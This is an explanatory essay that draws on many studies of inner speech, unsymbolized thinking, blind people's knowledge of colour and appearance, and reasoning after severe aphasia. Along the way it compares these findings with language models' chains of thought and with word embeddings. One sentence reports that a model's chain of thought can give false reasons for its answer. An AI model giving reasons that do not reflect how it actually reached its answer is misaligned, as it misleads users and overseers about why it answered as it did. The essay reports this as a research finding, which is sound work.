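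Sampling can show that someone rarely uses inner speech, but not that they never do, because the beeper catches only a few moments. In a 2008 study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt, five of thirty participants reported no inner speech in any sample, though they may still have talked to themselves between beeps.

Brain recordings offer a check that doesn't depend on self-report. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* found that activity in those areas is higher when people report louder inner speech, so the reports correspond to something measurable. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) describes a participant, T12, who memorised sequences of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told T12 to use words, but a computer program could identify the arrows at better than chance from activity in part of the motor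 cortex, probably because T12 was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". A similar test of people who report no inner speech could help show whether they lack it or are just unaware of it.

### Thoughts without words or images

Sampling also revealed thoughts that people experienced without words or images, which Hurlburt calls *unsymbolized thinking*. When the beeper sounded, a participant named Abigail was wondering whether her friend Julio would bring his car or his truck when he gave her a lift that afternoon. She reported no words and no picture of either vehicle. In the 2008 study, such thoughts appeared in 22% of samples, and inner speech in 26%. Most participants reported at least one unsymbolized thought.

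Krempel uses these reports to challenge the view that every conscious thought involves sensory imagery, whether a picture or the imagined sound of words. She mainly uses "conscious thought" to mean a thought that a person can reason with, act on and report. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Peter Carruthers defend the view and think people who report thoughts without imagery are mistaken. Carruthers suggests that these people may have forgotten the imagery, or may have inferred their thoughts from their own behaviour.

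One of his examples is Diane, who was standing in front of the cereal shelves in a shop and reported wondering whether to buy a box. She could have inferred that from where she was standing. But Krempel points out that she also reported thinking that she rarely ate breakfast, that the cereal might go to waste, that it cost money, and that she disliked buying groceries because the decisions were too hard. She would not have needed to invent all this to explain what she was doing in the shop. Carruthers suggests that Abigail silently asked herself the question just before the beep. Krempel replies that even so, the thought was still available to her after the words had gone.

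People with total aphantasia, who report no imagery in any sense, are an even greater problem for Carruthers and Prinz. If conscious thought requires imagery, either these people never think consciously or they are wrong about what all their thoughts are like. Krempel finds both unlikely, since these people plan, remember and decide like anyone else. But her evidence is stronger for visual imagery than for inner speech, because the objective tests of aphantasia have focused on vision. She acknowledges that researchers do not know whether people with total aphantasia lack inner speech.

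Some people without an inner voice describe thinking in "unheard" words: they are aware of particular words but don't hear a voice. Krempel suggests that their brains may choose the words, grammar and even sounds of a sentence, but stop before producing an imagined voice. Nedergaard and Lupyan similarly raise the possibility that unsymbolized thinking uses the same processes as inner speech, without the conscious sound or feeling of speaking. It might instead be a different kind of thought. Krempel makes a good case that people can think consciously without experiencing words or images, but that doesn't show that they think without language.

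### Is a chain of thought like inner speech?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares a model that writes out a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, because the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. Models that do not show these steps to the user remind him of inner speech. Models do better on many problems when they write out their steps, yet people who report little or no inner speech can evidently reason. Two of the people who scored low on inner speech in Nedergaard and Lupyan's study had a doctorate or a law or medical degree.

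A language model may need to write while it reasons because writing gives it more computation, rather than because reasoning has to be in words. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a model performs one step of internal calculation for every word it produces. If it has to answer immediately, it has only one step to find the answer. Writing an intermediate result gives it another step, which can build on everything it has written so far. People can keep working on a problem in silence for as long as they like, whether or not any words come to mind.

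Models write more on problems that people find harder. *The cost of thinking*, from MIT News, reports that Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and models the same seven kinds of problems, and the models wrote more on those that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for one model, the average correlation between people's time and the length of the model's output was 0.57 within a kind of problem and 0.97 across kinds, where 1 would be a perfect match.

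Critics objected that models might simply have learned to write a lot, since one produced a lengthy answer even to 2 + 2. Hu and Wang tested this by giving two models three levels of "reasoning effort". The match with human response times hardly changed, but this was a weak test on arithmetic, where the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. Sums that require carrying a digit were more informative. People take longer over them when the problem is in numerals, but not reliably when it is in words, and the larger model wrote more in the same cases. A general habit of writing at length would not explain this pattern.

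Even a perfect match would not show that people and models both reason in words, because the researchers timed people's answers but did not measure their inner speech. De Varda doubts that the models use language to think, because their written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He believes the actual computation is probably abstract and non-linguistic, as he thinks it is in people.

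Chains of thought can also give false reasons for a model's answer, as Chalmers notes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cautiously compares this to how people simplify many simultaneous processes into a step-by-step story. Writing out steps does not always help, either. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* examined six tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse, and found that writing out steps also made models worse on three of them.

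It is even harder to tell whether a model has anything like inner speech when it isn't solving a problem. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to act as a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks, then sorted its 509 remarks into categories such as plans, questions and exclamations. The proportions closely matched those in one study of children talking to themselves (a correlation of 0.93), but not those in another (0.01). Liang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences between the tasks. But GPT-4o's training data included many descriptions of how children talk, so it could have imitated them well without using the remarks to guide anything.

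### Reasoning steps that are not words

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) tested whether a language model's intermediate steps have to be in words. They added tokens with no assigned meaning to the vocabularies of several models and trained the models to produce a short string of these tokens instead of written steps.

The training began with problems and worked solutions in ordinary language. The model could use the worked solution when processing the string of new tokens, but only the problem and the string when producing the answer, so any help from the worked solution had to pass through the string. The researchers then removed the worked solutions and trained the model to generate strings from the problem alone. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to favour strings that led to good answers.

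On tests of mathematics, following instructions and combining several facts, the resulting models performed about as well as models that wrote out their steps, while using up to 11.6 times fewer tokens for the intermediate steps. The models still needed intermediate steps to work out the answer, but those steps did not have to be sentences.

Some models have learned from language and then reasoned without writing any, so people's ability to think without inner words does not show that a system trained on language cannot reason.

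The result also does not show that reasoning can develop without language, because the models learned to use the new tokens from solutions written in words, after earlier training on large amounts of text. People who report no inner voice have also learned a language and use it with others. Learning a language may have given them ways of reasoning that they can now use without experiencing words.

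## What do people born blind learn from words, and what from touch and movement?

People born blind learn language without seeing the things it describes. Anything they know about how things look must come from other people's words, from their remaining senses, or from reasoning about what they learn in those ways.

John Locke argued that no explanation could give a blind person an understanding of light or colour. Someone who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat the sentence while believing that "yellow" named the flower's texture. David Hume, who held that simple ideas copy earlier sense impressions, also concluded that a blind man could have no notion of colour. As late as the 1930s, educational psychologists called visual words in the speech of blind people "verbalisms" because they thought the words meant nothing to the speaker.

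### What blind people know about seeing

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of Kelli, a four-year-old blind from birth. When told to look, Kelli held out her hands, and when asked to make sure her mother couldn't see an object, she hid it in her pocket. She knew that physical things have colours and thoughts don't, and that other people could see colours with their eyes but she could not.

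Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, looked for finer distinctions in adults. They asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to each rate 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning, from 1 to 7. Both groups distinguished brief acts of looking, such as peeking, from long ones, such as staring, and steady light from flashes. On verbs of seeing, the blind group's ratings were indistinguishable from the sighted group's, and blind people disagreed among themselves no more than sighted people did.

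Blind people's understanding of colour words is less uniform. When sighted people rate how alike colours are, their ratings form a wheel, from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red. Bedny and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, some blind adults reproduced the wheel, while others gave answers far from the typical order. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many blind people also share sighted people's colour associations, such as red with hot and blue with cold. So people can learn how colours relate to one another without seeing any, but they learn it more reliably by sight.

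Locke may well have been right that a blind person cannot know what seeing red is like, and none of this evidence shows otherwise. But in his marigold example he also claimed that a blind speaker would not even know what kind of property a color word names, and Kelli did know this at age four.

### Animals known mostly by name

People may know how words relate without knowing how particular things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested knowledge of animals because most people, blind or sighted, have never handled animals such as rhinoceroses. They compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with 35 more sighted people online. Participants ranked animals by size and height. They also sorted cards naming thirty animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour.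 The cards were in Braille for the blind group and in print for the sighted.

Kim and colleagues wanted to separate two ways of learning from language. If blind people remember what sighted people say, for example that elephants are grey, the two groups should disagree most about whatever is hardest to put into words. If blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, the groups should agree on features that go with the kind, however hard those are to describe.

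The researchers measured how easily each property can be put into words by asking the sighted participants to label their piles. They scored the labels on an index that rises when people use fewer words and agree on them. Colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. People said "black and white" for the pile with the panda and the zebra, but gave long and inconsistent descriptions of shapes.

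Blind participants did worst on the colour of animals, but they should have done best on it if they had mainly remembered descriptions. Their sortings correlated with those of sighted participants at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants consistently made piles of white, pink, black or grey animals, but blind participants made no such piles. More than 30% of blind participants gave answers indistinguishable from those of sighted people for shape, texture, height and size, but none did for colour.

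The mistakes are more informative than the averages because they suggest that blind participants inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, which would follow from knowing that both are land mammals and that most land mammals are furry. Hardly any sighted participants agreed. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The same reasoning sometimes led blind participants to a better answer. They were more likely than sighted participants to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%), which is correct, though the scales are too fine to see easily.

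Blind participants also knew more about groups of animals than about individual species. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows. Kim and colleagues conclude that people get knowledge of appearance from language mostly indirectly, by learning what kinds of animals there are and which features go with each kind.

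Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Locke's theory could explain part of the result. He thought a blind person, who already knows shapes by touch, could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, but not its colour. "Round" would then mean the same to blind and sighted people, while "white" would connect only to other words for a blind person. Since blind people do learn a good deal about colour, Kim and colleagues doubt that this theory fully explains the result, but their data do not rule it out. If Locke was even partly right, the agreement about shape does not show what words can teach by themselves, because the blind people had handled round things all their lives.

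### Word association or inference?

In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) replied that Kim and colleagues had dismissed a simpler explanation too early. People might learn what an animal looks like from the words that tend to appear near its name, without reasoning about kinds. Lewis and colleagues tested this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which it occurs.

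Suppose we count how often three animal names appear near three other words in a small collection of text:

| | near "fly" | near "eat" | near "swim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| pigeon | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| shark | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Each row is a list of three numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

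cosine = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of first arrow × length of second arrow)

All three arrows have length 10, since 6² + 8² = 100. For crow and pigeon the cosine is (48 + 48 + 0)/100 = 0.96, and for crow and shark it is (0 + 48 + 0)/100 = 0.48. Crows come out more like pigeons than like sharks, even though no sentence compared them and "crow" and "pigeon" never had to appear together. Practical systems give each word a few hundred numbers, which they learn by trying to predict which words occur near each other rather than by counting.

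Lewis and colleagues used embeddings of this kind to sort Kim's animals. They guessed each animal's skin by checking whether its name lay closer to "scales", "skin", "fur" or "feathers", and the guesses were well above chance. The distances between animal names also partly matched biological classification and people's sortings by shape. The match for colour was weak, and Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* that it held only for the blind group. None of the correlations with people's animal sortings exceeded about 0.4.

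The embeddings did better on words for light. Their similarities correlated at 0.59 with sighted people's ratings of verbs such as "sparkle" and "flare", and at 0.63 with blind people's. The two groups' ratings correlated with each other at 0.90. Text statistics therefore contained a good part of what people know about these words, but people who had never seen light agreed with sighted people much more closely than the embeddings did.

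Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019). They agreed that language is probably a key source of what blind people know, and disputed only how it works. The embeddings made mistakes that no person made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish. They matched people reasonably well on shape but not on texture, though blind and sighted people agreed on both. Kim and colleagues think this is because an animal's kind largely determines its shape, and embeddings capture kind better than anything else. In their invented example, anyone who hears that florbs are a type of bird knows at once that florbs have wings and feathers, without repeatedly encountering "florb" near "feathers".

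The florb example is a good argument against 2019-style embeddings, which require training on a word in many contexts. But it does not distinguish people from text-trained systems in general, because current language models also make this inference from a single sentence.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, questioned Kim and colleagues' assumption that colour is easy to learn from descriptions because it is easy to describe. People rarely say what everyone can see. The researchers searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the thirty animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. For example, "white elephant" was more common than "grey elephant". When speakers gave an animal a colour, it was the typical colour only a quarter of the time. Blind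 people's poor knowledge of animal colours is therefore compatible with learning from descriptions, if the descriptions they hear are misleading.

Ostarek and colleagues also call the inference account circular, because people must learn kinds such as "bird" before they can infer anything from them, and they probably learn those kinds from language. Savic repeats the objection in *Seeing Through Language*, a talk about the speech that a blind child hears. The objection doesn't rule out inference. Kim and colleagues already accept that blind people may learn from language which animals are birds, and a child who has learned this from many conversations can still infer a new bird's other traits from one sentence about it. But the objection does undermine the claim that inference comes first, because every inference about florbs depends on something the person has already learned about birds.

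*Comparing language input in homes of blind and sighted children* analysed day-long recordings and found equal amounts of "visual" speech in both kinds of home. The differences in colour knowledge between blind and sighted people seem to come from what sighted people in general leave unsaid, rather than from parents avoiding the subject.

Anceresi and colleagues looked for signs that blind people depend more on word associations than sighted people do. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 Italians blind since before the age of three, and 21 sighted people, heard real and invented words and pressed a key to say which were real. For each real word, they calculated its average cosine similarity to its five nearest neighbours among 20,000 common words. Both groups recognised words with close neighbours faster, and the effect was stronger in the blind group. But the difference was only just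 statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the experiment didn't test what people know about the things words refer to, such as what a hippo's skin is like.

Both sides agree that people born blind acquire much of what they know about appearance from language. Whether they do so by association or inference is hard to determine, because word embeddings can contain the results of inference without performing any. A learner who tracks which words occur together will place robins near other birds, and may say that robins have feathers as if it had inferred this from their being birds. To test whether blind people make such inferences, researchers need questions whose answers nobody states.

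### Colours that have a reason

In 2021, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues asked blind and sighted adults whether two things of the same kind are likely to be the same colour. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but the National Eye Institute (2021) reported that they understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Both groups also thought two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars, because a stop sign's colour serves its function and a car's does not. The groups also agreed about invented objects, which they could not have judged by remembering a description.

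Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended this to the number of colours an object has. They asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults about sixty manufactured objects, in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, many colours would help one object serve its purpose but would be useless or distracting in the other.

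On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. Another group had rated how much many colours would help each object do its job, and these ratings predicted both groups' estimates almost equally well, with correlations of 0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people. But blind and sighted participants explained their estimates differently. One sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, whereas a blind participant reasoned that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

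The explanations fit the idea that blind people infer an object's appearance from its purpose, but participants gave them after making their estimates, so they could partly be justifications. People often use "colourful" when talking about children's books, so word association might produce the same estimates. Hauptman and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the questions, and its estimates correlated with those of both groups at about 0.5. They describe the version they used as trained only on text, but OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that accepts images, so it is a doubtful example of what text alone can teach.

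Another finding that Hauptman and colleagues cite is harder to explain by simple association. Smaller language models sometimes name an unusual colour for an object, such as green for a banana, apparently because people mention unusual colours more often. Blind people may not know that bananas are yellow, but they don't seem to assume that the colour they hear mentioned most is the normal one.

Both colour studies recruited small samples of blind volunteers who probably had more education than average, and Hauptman's took place at the national convention of an American organisation of blind people. The results show what people can learn without sight, but they don't establish that every blind person learns it.

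### How much, as well as which way

Knowing why something happens tells people the direction of an effect, but not always its size. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, using short stories in which an observer either glanced or stared at another person from right next to them, across the street or the far end of the block. Twenty blind and forty sighted adults rated how likely the observer was to notice features of different sizes, from a pea-sized mole to a T-shirt.

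Wang and colleagues fitted the ratings with a model in which visibility is a product of powers. Leaving out the effect of how long the observer looked, it has the form:

visibility = constant × size^a × distance^b

In simple optics, the apparent size of a small object is roughly its real size divided by its distance, which corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. The fitted value of *b* was −0.12 for blind participants, −0.36 for sighted people of similar age and education, and −0.26 for a younger sighted group. Doubling the distance therefore cut the modelled visibility by about 8% for the blind group and by 22% and 16% for the sighted groups. All three groups knew that distant and small things are harder to see, but the blind participants thought distance and size mattered less and that seeing was easier overall.

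The blind participants understood the distances. When asked how long it would take to walk across the street or to the end of the block, they gave estimates similar to those of sighted people. Wang and colleagues had predicted the pattern because people often describe things as "near" or "far" but seldom say by how much. But the two sighted groups also differed from each other, so not all of the variation comes from blindness. Akshi, Pernell and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 judged such scenarios much as people did but underestimated how well people can see, whereas the blind participants overestimated it, so learning about vision without being able to see does not always skew estimates in the same direction.

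### What the hands know

Blind people also learn about objects by handling them. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, distinguish properties that only sight reveals, such as colour, from those another sense can supply, such as size and shape. On this view, a blind person can learn a cup's shape by touch and need not rely on language for it.

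Dutriaux and Bottini tested whether touch is part of the meaning of visual words by asking 25 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood, and 25 sighted people, to memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar". Participants learned some lists with their hands resting on a table and others with their hands behind their back. Both groups were worse at remembering phrases about taking and other manual actions when their hands were behind their back. For phrases about seeing, posture affected only the blind group, so the hands do seem to play some part in what "see" means to them. But holding their hands behind their back improved the blind group's memory for these phrases, and Dutriaux and Bottini had expected it to make their memory worse.

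Blind people's knowledge differs most from sighted people's when it concerns things they can't explore by touch or movement, for which they depend most on words. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) asked people to convey words by silent gestures and to list the features of things. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for objects they could pick up. The largest differences were for animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* likewise found that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds or two mammals are than about how similar two places are.

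### Space without sight

In most experiments on spatial reasoning, by contrast, nobody described anything to the participants. In 1976 Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback adapted the mental rotation task so that people could do it by touch. Participants felt two shapes, one of them turned, and judged whether they were the same or mirror images. The larger the angle, the longer they took, whether they had been blind from early life, had lost their sight later, or were sighted and blindfolded. The early-blind group was slower and made more errors than the other two.

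The rise in response time therefore doesn't require ever having seen. But this result doesn't show that language could provide the layout that people rotate, because the participants learned it by touch.

When Kelli was two and a half, Landau, Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke ran an experiment in which they placed four landmarks in a room, one of them her mother, and walked her from her mother to each of the other three and back. They then asked her to go straight from one of those three to another, along a route she had never taken. She headed in roughly the right direction more often than she would have by chance.

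To find a new route, Kelli had to combine what she had learned on separate walks. If *p* and *q* are the lengths of two walks from her mother, and *C* is the angle between them, the length *r* of the direct path between their far ends follows from the geometry of triangles:

r² = p² + q² − 2pq × cos C

Some record of distances and angles must have guided the toddler, though she presumably did not calculate her routes explicitly. She could not have learned the new routes from a verbal list, because no list included them. However, her paths often curved, and some psychologists doubted how much one child's results could show.

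Adults can also transfer a layout from one scale to another. *Adults’ spatial scaling of tactile maps* tested people who went blind early, people who lost their sight between the ages of 3 and 39, and blindfolded sighted people. Participants felt a target on a raised map and then marked the same position on a surface of a different size. Blind participants were as accurate as sighted ones, and faster. The early-blind group seemed to use relative distances, such as a third of the way across, instead of mentally stretching or shrinking the whole map.

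Early blindness clearly impairs performance on some other tasks. In 2014 Monica Gori and colleagues played three sounds from different positions and asked whether the second was closer to the first or to the third. People born blind were much worse at this than blindfolded sighted people, although they were about as good at telling whether one sound came from further to the side than another. Gori and colleagues think that children normally use vision to calibrate their sense of where sounds are. If so, people may be able to learn the order of positions by hearing alone, but not to judge the distances between them very well.

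In a 2006 study of spatial reasoning from sentences, Markus Knauff and Elisabeth May asked sighted people and people born totally blind to draw conclusions from stated relations between things. The blind participants were slower and less accurate on every type of problem. But, much like people with aphantasia, they were not distracted by irrelevant mental images, which made sighted people do worse. They could reason about relations they had only heard described, although they had also explored real spaces since infancy.

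### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scholar William Molyneux asked Locke whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which by sight on first being able to see. For a long time the only evidence came from occasional operations, beginning with William Cheselden's removal of cataracts in the early eighteenth century.

Richard Held and colleagues tested the question in India in 2011 with five children, aged 8 to 17, who had gained useful sight through surgery. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* recounts that the children had previously had very little or no eyesight. Within two days of the operation, Held's team showed or handed them an object resembling a toy building block, then asked them to pick it out from a pair. When the children first saw the object and then chose by sight, they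 were right more than 90% of the time, so they could see well enough to tell the objects apart. When they first felt it and then chose by sight, they were right 58% of the time, little better than guessing.

The immediate answer to Molyneux's question is therefore no. But some of the children improved greatly within days, without any training from the researchers. That seems too fast for them to have relearned shape from scratch. They may have needed to learn how edges and corners look, and could then use what they already knew from touch.

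The children had trouble recognising shapes, not reasoning about them. A person could know everything about the geometry of a cube and still fail Molyneux's test on the first day of sight. Similarly, a text-trained model that could not recognise a cube in a photograph might still reason correctly about its corners.

People born blind provide much stronger evidence that language suffices for learning about appearance than for learning about space. They can't perceive colour through any other sense, yet they know how colours relate, which things are likely to match and why a manufacturer would use many colours. They must have learned this from language and what it helped them work out. But their spatial skills developed as they reached, walked and listened, and no experiment has separated those skills from that experience. For example, a blind person who hears "the chair is to the left of the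 door" can draw on experience of going through doors and bumping into chairs.

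## Does reasoning survive when language is lost or never learned?

Severe aphasia, in which brain damage destroys a person's grammar, takes away much more than an inner voice. The linguist Noam Chomsky predicted that a serious loss of language would bring a "severe deficit of thought" (quoted in The New York Times, 2024). If he is right, adults with severe aphasia should reason badly.

Some people who have lost language reason very well, but they learned to reason while they still had it. Deaf people who grew up without a language are better evidence on whether learning to reason requires one.

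### Causes and beliefs

Much of the evidence comes from one man, S.A., a retired police officer. When he was in his forties, an infection beneath the membranes around his brain led to extensive damage to the language areas of his left hemisphere. The psychologists Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported his case in 2000, and Adams (2020) reviews it in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*.

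Varley tests grammar with reversible sentences. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words, so only grammar shows who died. The patient hears or reads one of them and chooses between two pictures. Half of the sentences are passive, so it doesn't help to assume that whoever is named first did the killing. S.A. scored little better than chance. He also could not judge whether written sentences were grammatical, or compose a statement of his own in speech or writing.

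To test causal reasoning, Varley and Siegal showed S.A. a picture of an event, such as a car that had crashed into a tree, and asked him to point to its likely cause from a choice of an alcoholic drink, a helicopter or an axe. The wrong answers were also related to the picture, so he couldn't just choose the only related object. S.A. did well, and he also scored at the 84th percentile on Picture Arrangement, a part of a standard intelligence test where people arrange shuffled drawings into a story. But S.A. was a former policeman, so he presumably already knew that drunk driving causes crashes. The tasks show that he could still use what he knew about causes, but they are weaker evidence that he could discover a new one.

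Varley and Siegal also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. They showed S.A. a container with something unexpected inside, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and asked what another person would think it held. They first had to teach him what the question meant. He guessed how many balls were in a bag while they showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted the balls while they showed him a card with the word "really". On the test, he made some mistakes but scored well above chance.

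Another patient, M.R., got all five of his theory-of-mind questions right. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* describes a third, PH, who did almost perfectly on questions about false beliefs. PH had trouble even with embedded clauses, as in "she thinks that the box is empty", which some researchers believe children need in order to understand false beliefs.

Willems, Benn and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating without a functioning language system*, tested four patients with severe aphasia on a game played without words. Two players each had a token on a grid of nine squares. Only the sender knew where both tokens should end up, and the sender could tell the receiver only by moving a token. One patient succeeded 80% of the time as sender and 79% as receiver.

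Adams worries that patients who understood the instructions for such tasks must have had some language left. Varley told him that the researchers often needed gestures and drawings to explain the tasks. A patient could still have put the instructions into words in his head, but someone who cannot tell from a sentence whether the man or the lion died is unlikely to be reasoning in sentences.

### Arithmetic without grammar

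Arithmetic has something like grammar. The order of the numbers in 90 − 60 determines which one to subtract, much as word order determines who killed whom, and brackets group numbers as clauses group words. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) gave such problems to S.A. and two other men with severe aphasia: P.R., and S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical training.

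| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (of 66; guessing gives 16.5) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Subtractions in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders, such as 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60 (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
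| Calculations with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

To solve 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4], the three men had to start with the innermost brackets: 4 + 7 = 11, then 11 × 4 = 44, then 50 − 44 = 6. Working left to right would give 212. The men got between a fifth and a third of the bracket problems wrong, but only seven of their combined mistakes came from working left to right.

They don't seem to have calculated in number words either. When S.O. labeled sets of counters, he wrote the right numeral every time but the right number word only 14% of the time, yet he solved 19 of 20 ordinary subtractions.

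Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. Mathematics and language may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or they may share one that the men could still use with numerals but no longer with words. On either explanation, the men could do the calculations without translating them into sentences.

### Finding a rule

People practise arithmetic at school, so the men may have relied on old routines. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), including Varley and Fedorenko, tested whether people with severe aphasia can discover rules for themselves. They retested S.A., now 78, and also tested G.S., a 50-year-old man who had had a stroke.

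In each problem, a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose that [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7], and [6, 8] becomes [8, 6, 8]. The rule might be to copy the last number to the front. It might also be to mirror the list, writing it backwards and then forwards with the middle number used only once. Both rules fit these examples, but for [8, 4, 2], copying gives [2, 8, 4, 2] while mirroring gives [2, 4, 8, 4, 2]. Mirroring is correct, so anyone who had settled on copying would learn that it was wrong and have to think of another rule.

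The men wrote their answers on paper, and the researchers stopped testing a rule after four correct answers in a row. Such a run is very unlikely to be luck, because each answer could be any of 111,111 lists of up to five digits. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither man's performance differed reliably from that of forty people without brain damage. G.S. could also sketch some of the rules he had found.

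Both men then took a matrices test similar to Raven's. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above average for their ages, or better than roughly 99% and 96% of people. Yet both men scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar, and had great difficulty with sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

The list problems are better evidence than the earlier tasks because nobody could solve them from memory. The men had to form a hypothesis, test it, and replace it when it failed.

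### What the language network does during reasoning

Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They located each person's language network, the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words, then compared activity there during harder and easier versions of each reasoning task. Seventeen people did the list and matrix tasks, and 23 did a deduction task.

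| Comparison | Difference in language network activity (% change in signal) | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than invented words | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a list rule rather than applying a known one | 0.26 | Yes |
| Harder rather than easier pattern problems | 0.15 | No |
| Harder rather than easier deductions | −0.04 | No |

The language network responded a little more when people were searching for a rule, but this increase was only about a sixth of the difference between its responses to sentences and to invented words. Its total response was also smaller than its response to reading invented words. Some volunteers may have silently named a rule, such as "reverse", once they thought of it.

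*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network responds when healthy people interpret pictures of events. But people with severe aphasia can interpret such pictures as well as anyone else, so the response doesn't mean that people need the network for the task.

The evidence about deduction is weaker. In an easier problem, people read that if a block is large, it isn't yellow, and that this block is large. They then judged whether it followed that the block isn't yellow. In a harder one, they read the same rule, learned that the block was yellow, and had to conclude that it wasn't large. The language network was very active during both because people were reading sentences. It was no more active during the harder deductions, but this comparison would miss any contribution that language made equally to both. S.A. and G.S.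 could not take this test because it used sentences. The matrices test involves some deduction, since people have to rule out wrong answers, but it also involves finding rules.

Searching for the rules behind lists and solving matrices mainly engaged the *multiple demand network*, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks. Deduction engaged other frontal and parietal areas.

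### Is language mainly for communication?

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) draw on findings like these to argue that no kind of thinking tested so far requires language, at least in adults. On their view, people use language to share thoughts that they form in some other way, and it contributes to human intelligence mainly by letting each generation pass on what it knows.

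Fedorenko and colleagues add that people can have good language and poor reasoning. People with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome have intellectual disabilities, but their vocabulary and grammar can be close to typical. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is not "sufficient" for thought, meaning that having a language doesn't guarantee that a person can reason. The claim that language alone suffices for intelligence is different, because it is about what training on language can produce.

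They also argue that languages have the features we would expect of an efficient code for communication. Common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together in a sentence. Ambiguity is useful in conversation because listeners can work out the meaning from context, which lets speakers reuse short words. But ambiguity would be strange in a medium for thought, since our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us. Interviewed by Michalowski in *Separating logic and language*, Kean similarly says that logic requires a precision that language often lacks.

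These are good reasons to think that communication has shaped language, but they don't show that people use it only to communicate. People use writing to work out sums as well as to send letters. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words and symbols can help with some tasks, but the philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times that they still go too far in separating language from thought. Watumull goes further in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts. His case rests on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, so it does not explain how S.A. found 19 rules.

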